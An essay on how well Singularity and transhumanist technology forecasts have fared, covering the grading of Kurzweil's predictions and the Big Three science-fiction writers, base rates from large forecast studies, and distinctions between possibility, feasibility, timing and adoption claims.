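# The track record of singularity and transhumanist technology forecasts, and how to judge feasibility claims

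## What the forecasts claim, and what "feasible" can mean

The Singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to exceed their present limits of body, mind and lifespan. The two ideas share a history and many supporters, but transhumanism is an opinion about what is worth doing rather than a forecast. Their supporters have predicted thinking machines, molecular factories, indefinite lifespans and minds copied into computers for some sixty years. Many of the predictions came with dates, a good number of which have passed.

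### From the intelligence explosion to the Singularity

The central argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to control it. Many later writers leave out that condition when they quote him.

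The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explained why the process should repeat. If people build a machine that is a better designer than any person, it can design a better machine than people can. Since people designed the first machine, it can improve on itself, and its successor can do the same. The argument doesn't establish how large each improvement will be. Suppose the first machine beats its makers by 10 units on some scale of intelligence, its successor adds 5, the next adds 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but the total gain never reaches 20.

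An explosion therefore needs a further premise about growth, which the philosopher Thorstad (2022) doubts in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He points out that even if machine intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold gain would take twenty years, and that most advocates have faster growth in mind.

Chalmers describes an argument for faster growth, which he calls the speed explosion and credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that two years of design work are enough to double the speed of computer processors, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those processors. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the next three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers grants that infinitely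 many doublings are physically impossible. But he also thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits, so a limited number of doublings could still increase speed greatly.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge named the event in 1983 and gave its best-known description in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He compared the event to the rise of human life on Earth and expected it within about thirty years. He saw four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that become "awake", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so close that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human mind. He argued that people will have to discard their models of the future once something smarter than them drives progress.

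Vinge also described what the world would look like if he was wrong. Single neurons might compute far more than most researchers assumed, so the computers of 1992 could have been ten billion times less powerful than the brain. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, and superhuman machine intelligence would never emerge. The passage is useful because readers can check these predictions.

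The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same word for a much wider programme. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expected computers to match human intelligence, microscopic robots to reverse ageing and work inside the brain, and people eventually to merge with their machines. He based these forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, his claim that technological progress speeds up further progress and so grows exponentially. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he kept his date of 2045 and stressed that he means "singularity" as a metaphor and that rates of change will stay finite.

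Anyone who grades the forecast of "the Singularity" has to specify whether they mean Vinge's version or Kurzweil's. A world with superhuman machines but no machinery in anyone's brain would fulfil the essential part of Vinge's forecast and leave much of Kurzweil's unfulfilled.

### The technologies in the bundle

Human-level AI, molecular manufacturing and brain emulation all recur in this literature. Human-level AI is a machine that can match people across the ordinary range of intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's survey of the movement, *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), describes the other two. In molecular manufacturing, which the engineer Eric Drexler set out at book length in 1986, tiny "assemblers" would build almost any product by arranging its atoms. Brain emulation, or uploading, would involve scanning a particular brain in enough detail, reconstructing its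 network of neurons from the scan, and running the whole structure on a powerful computer. If it worked, the person's memory and personality would continue as software.

Advocates of radical life extension, the last of these forecasts, often speak of "longevity escape velocity". TIME's *Ray Kurzweil* reports his estimate that medical research currently gives people back about four months of life for each year they age. They would reach escape velocity if research gave back more than twelve months a year, because the time left before they died of ageing would then grow. According to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), he expects people to reach that point by 2030. Accidents would still kill people, and Kurzweil distinguished living as long as one wants from living forever.

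These technologies depend on one another. Kurzweil counts on AI to speed up medicine and on microscopic robots to finish reversing ageing. Bostrom mentions such robots as one way to scan a brain, and Chalmers treats brain emulation as one route to human-level AI. A delay in one technology can therefore delay the rest, and four forecasts by the same author may deserve less weight than four independent ones.

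According to its adherents, transhumanism makes no such forecasts. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word in 1957 for humanity transcending itself, and the philosopher Max More gave it its modern sense in 1990. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More calls it a common misconception that transhumanism essentially makes predictions. He writes that it includes goals but "nothing about specific means or schedules", and that expecting a Singularity is only one opinion within it. Bostrom holds that the transhumanist agenda would survive without any of the radical technologies, since genetic testing of embryos, memory-improving drugs and better prosthetics already raise the same questions.

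That defence works up to a point. A missed date counts against the forecaster but not against the view that longer lives would be good. But More grants that transhumanism depends on very general expectations of continued technological advance, and whether anyone can end ageing matters a great deal to someone who hopes for that above all.

### Four kinds of claim

People who argue about whether these technologies are "feasible" are often arguing about different things. Four claims need separating:

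- A **possibility claim** is a claim that the laws of nature allow a technology. It carries no date.
- A **feasibility claim** is a claim that people could build the technology with resources and knowledge they can plausibly obtain.
- A **timing claim** is a claim that the technology will exist by a stated date.
- An **adoption claim** is a claim that the technology will be in wide use by a stated date.

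For any one technology and date, the list runs from the weakest claim to the strongest. A technology in wide use by 2040 must exist by then, it can exist only if people can build it, and people can build only what physics allows. The probability therefore stays the same or falls with each line. A proof that physics forbids a technology would refute all four claims, whereas a product that nobody buys is evidence against only the adoption claim.

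Each kind of claim also needs different evidence. Evidence about whether a technology is possible comes from physics and chemistry. A feasibility claim needs something like a design, with its costs and missing parts listed. A timing claim needs evidence about how fast people are solving the remaining problems, and an adoption claim needs evidence about prices, habits, laws and rival products.

Much of the trouble with these forecasts comes from using evidence for a weak claim to support a stronger one. Part of Chalmers's case for human-level AI is that people will be able to emulate a brain. One of his reasons is that a computer can in principle simulate the brain's microscopic physics as closely as one likes. This supports the claim that emulation is possible, but it doesn't show that anybody could ever afford the computer. For that he has to rely on his other reason, the general progress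 of science. Bostrom is more careful about molecular manufacturing. He writes that even if physics allows it, how hard it will be and how long it will take are very difficult to settle in advance. Thorstad likewise argues that physical possibility is not enough to make runaway growth in intelligence credible.

Being able to build something also doesn't guarantee that anyone will. Vinge wrote, "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a country which bans it merely lets someone else get there first. Competition of that kind is a real force, but Vinge treats its outcome as certain. Chalmers instead says his conclusion holds unless "defeaters" intervene, by which he means disasters, a lack of desire to go ahead, or deliberate prevention.

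Videotex, an online service that people reached over the telephone line, shows how one of the four claims can be true while another is false. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, describes its history in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. In 1981 the French government began giving telephone subscribers free terminals for Minitel, a service they could use to look up numbers, buy train tickets, leave messages and order goods. By 1987 the French were using almost three million terminals. In the United States, some forty services together had about 750,000 customers, and in September of that year the *New York Times* wrote that the vision of an electronic society had "proved illusory". High costs and technical difficulties had kept the public away.

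Suppose a forecaster wrote in 1980 that by 1990 most American households would read the news, pay bills and book flights through videotex. The forecast's possibility claim was right, and France proved its feasibility claim on a national scale. Its timing claim was also right, since American companies were selling such services before 1990. Only its adoption claim was wrong, though a more modest version would have been fairly accurate for France.

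The doubters did no better in the long run. In 1987, sales figures supported the conclusion that Americans had no interest in online services, but the World Wide Web then made the same activities cheaper and easier. By 2000, more than a hundred million people had Internet access. Whether the imaginary forecaster of 1980 was wrong or merely early depends on whether the forecast was about videotex terminals or online services in general, a distinction forecasters seldom make.

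Forecasters do not always stay with the claim they seemed to make. Kurzweil once predicted displays in eyeglasses that would project images into the wearer's eyes. When a critic marked this as a miss, Kurzweil answered that some such systems existed and that he had never said they would be common. The prediction holds up as a timing claim, but readers who took it for an adoption claim have some reason to feel cheated.

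### Terms for judging a forecast

A forecast's horizon is the time from when it is made to the date it refers to. Good's horizon was about thirty-five years, and Kurzweil's for the Singularity was forty. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project, a study of forecasting skill, had horizons of one to six months, so success there is weak evidence about the reliability of forecasts like Kurzweil's.

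A base rate is how often similar claims have come true in the past. It gives forecasters a starting point before they consider the attractive details of the case, although people can disagree about which past claims are similar.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, their calibration is excellent if they gave each a 50% chance and poor if they gave each 90%. Good calibration alone does not show insight, since anyone can achieve it by giving even odds on coin tosses. A researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, searched for past long-range forecasts to learn from and found that few included probabilities.

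The same researcher found many forecasts too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. It came true early if "wide access" means thousands of users, but failed if it means billions.

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) rate a technology's maturity from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principle, to 9, where the complete system has been shown to work in actual use. They don't estimate how long it will take to reach the next level.

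### Examples chosen in hindsight

The Open Philanthropy researcher complains that most arguments over whether anyone can predict technology decades ahead are "purely anecdotal". Believers cite a few old forecasts that now look prescient, and sceptics a few that failed badly.

Kurzweil answers doubters by citing earlier doubters who were wrong. He recalls the biochemists of 1990 who thought sequencing the human genome would take a century, the sceptics of the mid-1980s who expected little of the Internet, and Garry Kasparov, who scorned computer chess in 1992 and lost to a computer five years later. He also acknowledges the opposite error, made by overexcited investors in the dot-com bubble. But he chose all these cases after he knew how they ended, and his critics choose cases against him in the same way. Rennie relates in IEEE Spectrum that when the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven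 of Kurzweil's predictions that seemed to have failed, Kurzweil protested that he had made more than a hundred in the same book and that reviewers should avoid selection bias. The protest is fair, but it applies equally to his own examples of mistaken doubters.

Lists of successful or failed forecasts prove little about a forecaster's accuracy. If a futurist publishes 200 bold forecasts, each with a one-in-ten chance of coming true, about 20 will succeed and 180 will fail. An admirer could fill a chapter with the successes, and a critic could fill one with the failures. Every example in both chapters could be accurate, but readers of either one would not learn what proportion of the forecasts came true.

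Memory probably skews the sample further. People like to repeat an expert's claim that something was impossible if somebody built it soon afterward. They rarely quote experts who correctly doubted a machine that never arrived, and they usually forget the machine's promoter too. To measure how often forecasts are right, someone has to gather every forecast from a given source and decide what would count as success before looking up what happened.

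## How graders have scored well-known futurists

Kurzweil makes a good test case because *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in hundreds of short statements, and the first two dates have passed. He scored his forecasts for 2009 at 94% and later at 86%, while one group of volunteers scored them at 30%. A sceptical reviewer who graded a mixed list of his forecasts gave him 7%. The graders mostly agree about what the world looked like on the forecast dates but disagree about how much he had promised.

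### Kurzweil's marks for himself

Kurzweil first gave a score for his own predictions in January 2010, in his reply to the blogger Anissimov. According to IEEE Spectrum, he counted 108 predictions for 2009 and marked 89 of them entirely correct. He called another 13 "essentially correct", meaning he expected them to come true within a few years. Together these make 102 out of 108, or 94%. Of the other six, three were partially correct, two were about ten years off, and one was wrong, though he said he had written it tongue in cheek.

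That October, Kurzweil (2010) issued a full report, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, with a verdict and a short argument for each prediction. He now counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book, and marked 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two categories make up 86% of the total, the figure his admirers usually quote. He had divided the book into 39 more predictions than in January, which lowered his score by eight points. The book doesn't mark where one prediction ends and the next begins, so every grader has to divide it somewhat arbitrarily.

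Some of Kurzweil's hits are real. He wrote in the 1990s that people would mainly use portable computers by 2009, and worldwide laptop sales passed desktop sales in the third quarter of 2008. He graded other predictions generously. He also predicted that the ten years up to 2009 would bring continuous economic expansion, "despite occasional corrections", and marked this correct even though the table below it shows real American output falling by about 2.4% in 2009. He gave himself full marks for forecasts that little would change, such as that the United States would still be the leading economy.

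### What volunteers made of the same book

The researcher Stuart Armstrong was dissatisfied with the ratings he could find, so he organised his own. He split the 2009 forecasts into 172 statements and recruited volunteers on a futurology forum and on Less Wrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Nine of the eighteen people who volunteered submitted ratings. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, each worked through the list in a different random order so that those who stopped early would not all grade the same statements. They rated each statement they reached from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide".

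Armstrong reported in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) that 42% of the ratings were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group, from a website where volunteers earn points for good works, was harsher, with 30% of ratings on the true side and 57% on the false side. Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment".

He also thought that even 30% was much better than chance. When a reader asked what the chance rate was and how anyone could calculate it, he replied that this was a subjective impression, because the predictions were too varied for a base rate. Two neighbouring statements about roads show the difficulty. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore scored 50%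 on roads, even though his bold forecast failed and the correct one predicted little change.

The volunteers may have been unfair to Kurzweil in other ways. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that graders may not know about the newest products and so mark a true statement false, but also suggested that Kurzweil may overestimate how widespread new products are. The software engineer Dan Luu, who reviewed several futurists in 2022, counted only 506 ratings in the volunteers' data, or about three per statement.

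Armstrong ran a second, much larger exercise in 2020. He divided Kurzweil's 1999 forecasts for 2019 into 105 statements, on which 34 assessors made 3,078 judgments. About 12% of the judgments were "true", another 12% "weakly true", about 15% "weakly false", and half "false". Kurzweil's forecasts for twenty years ahead scored considerably worse than his forecasts for ten years ahead.

The statement with the best average score was that the human underclass would still be an issue. The second best was that people would protect their privacy with near-unbreakable encryption while databases stored practically every move they made. Armstrong gave Kurzweil real credit for the privacy forecast, which was far from obvious in 1999. He also defended the underclass forecast, arguing that many people at the time expected utopian changes.

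Only five statements received the same rating from every assessor who rated them. All five were marked false, and all concerned virtual reality or something close to it. Kurzweil had written that by 2019 phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eye, and that people would sometimes be unable to tell whether a visitor was physically present. He had also predicted that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available and popular for medical examinations and for sex, and that some couples would prefer it even when they were in the same room.

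Luu objects that Armstrong's percentages count judgments, and that readers have mistaken them for percentages of predictions. Suppose 100 assessors grade 50 statements, and 12 of them call each statement true. Then 12% of the judgments are "true", even though 88 of the 100 assessors rejected each statement. Luu instead averaged the ratings for each of the 105 actual statements and rounded the result. Only three, about 3%, came out as "true".

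Luu calls the 12% figure nonsensical, partly because assessors could skip statements. That complaint is too strong for the 2019 data, since 24 of the 34 assessors graded the whole list and supplied over four-fifths of the judgments. His 3% can also mislead, because it doesn't mean that the assessors unanimously rejected the other 97%, though they thought most of the list wrong to some degree. An average rounds to "true" or "false" only if nearly all assessors agree. By Luu's own count, only 32 of the 105 statements averaged 4.5 or more, the "false" end of the scale, which leaves 70 between the two ends.

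### Luu's review of the futurists

Luu's main project was broader. To find out which forecasting methods work, he graded the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose forecasts were old enough and clear enough to grade. Using an existing list kept him from picking only people he expected to fail.

Luu graded Kurzweil on a Wikipedia list of predictions that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited to support the claim of 86% accuracy. Luu counted 4 correct out of the 59 he could rate, or 7%, and said a more generous reader might count 7 out of 62. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on roughly the first half of his book *Visions* (1997). Patrick Dixon, a business speaker, scored 10% on *Futurewise* (1998), the best result among the futurists with enough precise forecasts to score. John Naisbitt's and Alvin Toffler's forecasts were mostly too vague to grade, although Luu thought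 Naisbitt's general picture of the future was better than most. Gerard O'Neill, who expected many space colonies by about 2010, made few testable forecasts, and none were clearly correct.

Kurzweil's few correct forecasts were also dull. They included that the world economy would not collapse and that cochlear implants, which restore some hearing, would be widely used. The number of implants had been rising slowly and steadily before he wrote, and it continued to do so. Such successes provide little evidence for his law of accelerating returns, which his bold forecasts depend on.

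Luu argues that the futurists failed because they applied one or two big ideas to every subject and knew most of the subjects only superficially. Kaku thought quantum effects were the key to the future and expected the microprocessor to be obsolete by 2020. Dixon saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have a great many by 2005. He was roughly right about the price trend, but he also expected mobile phones and digital services to spread quickly, and these gave people little reason to want more lines.

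Luu also looked at people with better records. The programmer Steve Yegge scored about 4.5 out of 9 for computing forecasts he made in 2004. Internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s had no dates to score, but Luu thought they described the coming Internet with uncanny accuracy, including the rise of the browser as a platform more important than any operating system. These people knew their industry in detail and examined their own mistakes. Yegge, for example, thought that readers of Luu's review had graded him too generously. Luu contrasts him with a futurist who gave himself 5 out of 10 for a list that most online commenters scored at zero.

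The economist Bryan Caplan did best, winning all 23 of his public bets. He waits for someone to make an extreme claim and then bets against it, usually that things will stay as they are. This method works very well, but someone using it would rarely predict a big change.

The comparison is only suggestive. Luu acknowledges that he picked the accurate forecasters from memory, so he already knew they had done well. Most of Yegge's forecasts looked five to ten years ahead, a much shorter span than Kurzweil's longest. Expertise also didn't guarantee accuracy. As head of Microsoft, Steve Ballmer had information as good as his predecessors', yet he said the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market. Luu therefore has better evidence that superficial knowledge produces bad forecasts than that deep knowledge produces good ones.

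### How one record earns both 86% and 7%

Kurzweil and Luu both graded the three forecasts below. The lenient grades are Kurzweil's and the strict ones are Luu's.

| Forecast for 2009 | Lenient grade | Strict grade |
|---|---|---|
| Cables are disappearing. | Correct: wireless links are spreading, and the forecast didn't say that all cables had gone. | Wrong: cables had not come close to disappearing even by 2022. |
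| Computers with sharp displays range in size from rings, pins and credit cards up to thin books. | Essentially correct: some music players are little bigger than a credit card, and wrist computers exist. | Wrong: only the book-sized ones are in use, and the forecast named all four sizes. |
| People use displays built into eyeglasses. | Correct: some soldiers and consumers have them. | Wrong: pilots already used head-mounted displays in 1999. |

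Kurzweil graded the prediction about cables on the direction of change, while Luu graded it on how far the change had gone. The wording allows both readings. Luu marked the whole sentence about sizes wrong because parts of it were false, while Kurzweil looked for products that came close enough.

If a few military users are enough to make Kurzweil's eyeglasses forecast true in 2009, it was already true when he made it in 1999. Rennie makes the same argument in IEEE Spectrum about a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear into clothing and the surroundings by 2010. If that only meant that phones and tablets would do a computer's work, such devices were already on sale. Lenient graders should therefore apply their reading of a forecast to the year it was made as well, and give no credit if it was already true then.

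Strict grading also has faults. Luu worked from Wikipedia's summaries, so he sometimes held Kurzweil to the exact wording of a paraphrase. He was also inconsistent about how literally he read the forecasts. He passed the forecast that people would be able to talk to their computers, although he thought it missed the spirit of what Kurzweil meant. But he failed the one about computers making their own art and music by 2019 because it fell short in spirit, even though he called it arguably true on a technical reading.

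Lenience about dates explains little of the gap between Kurzweil's score and Luu's. Without the 12 "essentially correct" items, Kurzweil's score for 2009 drops from 86% to 78%. Most of the rest comes from generous readings of words such as "common" and "used". The two scores also cover different forecasts. Kurzweil marked his predictions for 2009, whereas Luu's list includes items for 1985, the early 2000s and 2019, which Armstrong's assessors graded much more harshly. For 2009 alone, the 30% to 42% from Armstrong's volunteers is the most credible range, because they graded the book's own statements and did not have their reputations at stake.

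### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and people kept telling him that nobody can foresee such things. In 2022 he commissioned a small firm, Arb Research, to grade the predictions in the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were known as the "Big Three" of science fiction. They were famous for their stories, so he was not selecting people already remembered as good forecasters.

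Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and scored hundreds of predictions in about eight weeks. Graders marked each prediction right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). They also rated its difficulty from 1 (generally known at the time) to 5 (prescient, with no trend behind it). Arb offered readers five dollars for each entry they could show was wrong.

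Karnofsky considered only predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead. By his count, Asimov got about half right, Clarke did about as well, and Heinlein got closer to 35%. He thought Asimov's correct predictions were impressive and Heinlein's were poor, since several of Heinlein's only ruled out things like time travel. Heinlein also made conflicting predictions about the common cold, that people would probably still be looking for a cure and that they would conquer it, so one of them was bound to be right. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concludes that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

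Karnofsky called the record "fine" and argued that current forecasts about AI should do better. He described the earlier forecasts as casual guesses by novelists who gave no probabilities and hardly any reasons, while current ones draw on surveys of researchers, thousands of hours of study and training in calibration. Even if current forecasts do no better than Asimov's, he argued, a one-in-two chance of an upheaval on the scale they predict deserves attention.

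Luu disputes both halves of the argument. Karnofsky left ambiguous cases and near misses out of his percentages, but Luu says near misses should count as misses. Luu also found passages among the "unambiguously right" answers that predict nothing. One is a string of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sport. Another says that computers "may well" help human creativity, which would be true whatever happened. Luu concedes that the three novelists still score well above the futurists he reviewed, even when he counts near misses as misses.

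Luu's other objection is that a careful method can't make up for guessed inputs. One report Karnofsky relied on models when AI will transform the world. According to Luu, its probability that this happens this century ranges from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing becomes, and nobody with deep expertise in chips had supplied the estimate of that price drop. The speed of AI progress since 2022 doesn't settle the dispute, because a forecast based on a guess can still turn out to be right.

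Karnofsky had answered part of the criticism in advance. He wrote that no numerical standard separates a good record from a bad one, and he told readers to look at the predictions and judge how hard they were. His verdict therefore rested more on Asimov's best forecasts than on any percentage, and Luu's corrections to the percentages don't discredit those forecasts. They show only that a thoughtful person can sometimes predict thirty or fifty years ahead. That is a reason to examine long-range forecasts one by one, but not to give any particular forecast about AI a 50% chance of being right.

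Software can now do some of the grading. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had OpenAI's model o1 find and score the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov. The model listed 15 predictions, while Arb had listed 14. Ten matched, and seven of those received the same score. Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The counts also varied between runs on the same article, from 12 to 17 for o1 and from 6 to 17 for an older model. Human graders also have trouble deciding what counts as one prediction.

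### Right but late?

Kurzweil's most appealing defence is that he sees what is coming and is sometimes a few years early. He illustrates this with a $20,000 bet he made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a computer would pass the Turing test before the end of 2029. To pass, a computer must converse so well that judges take it for a person. In a film that Kurzweil made, the computer fails in 2029 and passes in 2033, so Kapor wins the money. But Kurzweil asks whose picture of the future was right, since his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries and none of them says the date should be 2033.

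This point is fair for big, surprising forecasts. Somebody who predicted in the 1990s that machines would converse fluently, and missed the date by four years, told people more than somebody who thought it impossible. The bet still has three years to run, but critics who put such machines centuries away already look much further off than he does.

The defence that Kurzweil's forecasts are merely late can be tested only if someone says how late. Most of his forecasts describe things that stay true once they become true, so his score will rise with time, as anyone's would with such forecasts. Armstrong proposed two versions that can be tested. If Kurzweil is ten years too early, his picture of 2019 should fit 2029. If things take twice as long as he thinks, the twenty years from 1999 become forty, and the picture should fit 2039. December 2026 comes before both dates, so an assessment then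 can give only an interim result.

Several of the 2019 forecasts have since come true. Computers make pictures and music on request. Some people form deep attachments to artificial companions, and some believe that the programs they talk to are conscious. Speech recognition works, and phones translate conversations. Neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain, are widely used, although the genetic algorithms Kurzweil named alongside them are not. These were good forecasts, and a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed in 2020 that nobody would have predicted the advances in speech and translation by extrapolating from the methods of 1999.

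Other Kurzweil forecasts for 2019 are still false seven years later. People still do most of the driving, and no general law bans them from driving on highways without computer assistance. Reliable household robots are not in every home. Chips are made of silicon rather than the carbon nanotubes he expected, and data centres still buy spinning hard drives. Paper books are far from obsolete, and desks still have cables. The same commenter had already noticed when grading Kurzweil's earlier forecasts that he did much better on software than on hardware and biology. His forecasts were a few years too early about what programs would do and much further off about physical objects, so no single delay fits his record.

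Two other cases are evidence against a uniform delay. Kurzweil expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. According to Luu, he also moved his date for unlimited life expectancy from 2011 to 2029 between 2001 and 2016, a delay of 18 years in a span of 15. Outside events can also distort the grading. In 2020 a reader of Armstrong's results noticed that two failed forecasts, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, had come true. The cause was the pandemic, and most pupils later went back to their classrooms.

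Virtual reality is the hardest of Kurzweil's forecasts to defend, because he made it repeatedly and the technology fell short each time. In his 2005 talk he predicted full immersion by 2010, with images written directly onto the retina. He also applied for patents on a system in which a person in goggles and a sensor-lined suit would feel and move through a humanoid robot beside someone far away. As of 2026, headsets are good enough for games and some training, but few people routinely use them to meet, and no product gives a convincing sense of touch over the whole body.

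Kurzweil's 1999 book said that by 2009 games would routinely surround players with sights and sounds, and that virtual places with "full visual realism" would have replaced online chat rooms. He marked both forecasts correct. His evidence for the first was consoles such as the Nintendo Wii, which people play in front of a television, and his evidence for the second included video calls on Skype. Because he graded so leniently, he could not have told from his score for 2009 that his forecasts for 2019 were in trouble.

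## How large collections of technology forecasts have scored

A single futurist's score depends partly on that person's style and luck, so several researchers have graded long lists of forecasts from research institutes, government agencies and expert panels. The best-known success rates range from 14% to 76%, but the researchers defined success in very different ways.

### *The Year 2000*

In 1967, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist and co-founder of the Hudson Institute, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reported how a panel of eight experienced people from industry and universities graded the list.

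Panellists rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (one that made them ask what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking), with 3 meaning that the innovation had not happened yet but still might. About 45 of the hundred forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better, which Albright counted as accurate. The four best-rated forecasts concerned cheap worldwide communication, the business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. The four worst included two forecasts of human hibernation, one for hours or days and the other for months or years, and one about using nuclear explosives for digging and mining.

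This pass mark is fairly strict. If seven panellists gave a forecast a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed. The futurist Andy Hines later graded the same hundred forecasts and found that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% had come close. Counting the near misses would raise the success rate from 49% to 74%. Hines had already read Albright's results, so his agreement with them is not independent evidence.

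Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields, including aerospace, health, materials and defence. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with about 50% or less in every other field.

Muehlhauser (2017), a researcher at Open Philanthropy, accepted Albright's grades and asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. Kahn and Wiener wrote that at least one responsible expert would call each innovation highly likely, and that they would probably agree "with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". That could mean they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to happen, or only that they thought 90 to 95 had a good chance.

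A second list in the book helps to decide between these readings. It contains 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. Since they thought the main hundred more likely than these, Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the hundred more than 83%. If they had been well calibrated, they would have got more than 83 right, but they got about 45. The inference depends heavily on a casual phrase, but even if a good chance meant only 65%, about 60 of the innovations should have happened.

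### Grading the date as well as the event

Kahn and Wiener set one deadline for their whole list, so an innovation that arrived decades early still counted in their favour. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) were stricter about dates. They counted a forecast as successful only if the event came within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year. For a forecast made in 1990 of an event in 2000, that meant between 1997 and 2003.

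*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, by two US Army researchers, Kott and Perconti (2018), summarises Fye and colleagues' results. Forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38 to 39% of the time, and those eleven or more years ahead 14% of the time. Fye and colleagues had removed forecasts more than 20 years ahead as outliers, so the 14% is weak evidence about horizons as long as Kurzweil's. They also found that quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, gave the most accurate forecasts, while experts' forecasts included the most events that eventually happened. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and that quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

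Muehlhauser then commissioned the same team to study longer-term forecasts. Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same 30% rule to forecasts made at least ten years ahead. The researchers pre-registered the study, filing their plan publicly before they began so that they could not adjust it to get a more pleasing result. Muehlhauser picked source documents that looked careful and serious, including United Nations reports, NASA studies, *The Year 2000* and a 1964 study by RAND, a research institute the US government had created to advise its air force. Mullins's team found 761 gradable forecasts in them and managed to check 435.

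About 35% of these forecasts succeeded, and the drop at long horizons disappeared. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at eleven to twenty years and 36% beyond that. The technology forecasts alone scored 37%, so the many forecasts about population or the economy don't explain the difference from the earlier study. Muehlhauser's documents may have been better than average. In any case, 14% is not a reliable base rate for long-range technology forecasts.

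The steady score is also less impressive than it looks, because the 30% rule becomes easier to satisfy as the horizon grows. A ten-year forecast counts as correct if the event falls within a seven-year window, while a thirty-year forecast gets a nineteen-year window. Assuming that events are spread evenly over 59 years, Mullins estimated that a blind guess would succeed 12% of the time at ten years and 32% at thirty. Ten-year forecasts succeeded 34% of the time, almost three times as often as guesses would. Forecasts beyond twenty years succeeded 36% of the time, only slightly more often than a guess would at thirty years. The estimate is rough and makes guessing look better than it is, because it assumes that every predicted event eventually happens.

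Mullins also compared methods:

| Method | Successes | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 38 | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 15 | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios | 40 | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 10 | 61 | 16% |

Blind guesses averaged 21%, so expert opinion did worse than guessing. Mullins nevertheless concludes that every method is better than guessing. The statistical test behind this claim could show only that a method was worse than guessing. The experts' score was not quite low enough to show that, but this doesn't mean they did better than chance.

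The low score for expert forecasts doesn't show that experts are useless, because nearly all of those forecasts came from the RAND study and the score may reflect that one document. The quantitative forecasts came from three documents, with success rates from 20% for a report on farming to 68% for a NASA study. Differences between subjects and authors may explain much of the apparent difference between methods. The new data also contradict the earlier finding that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen. Only 19 of 58 expert forecasts had come true at any date, compared with 52 of 78 quantitative ones.

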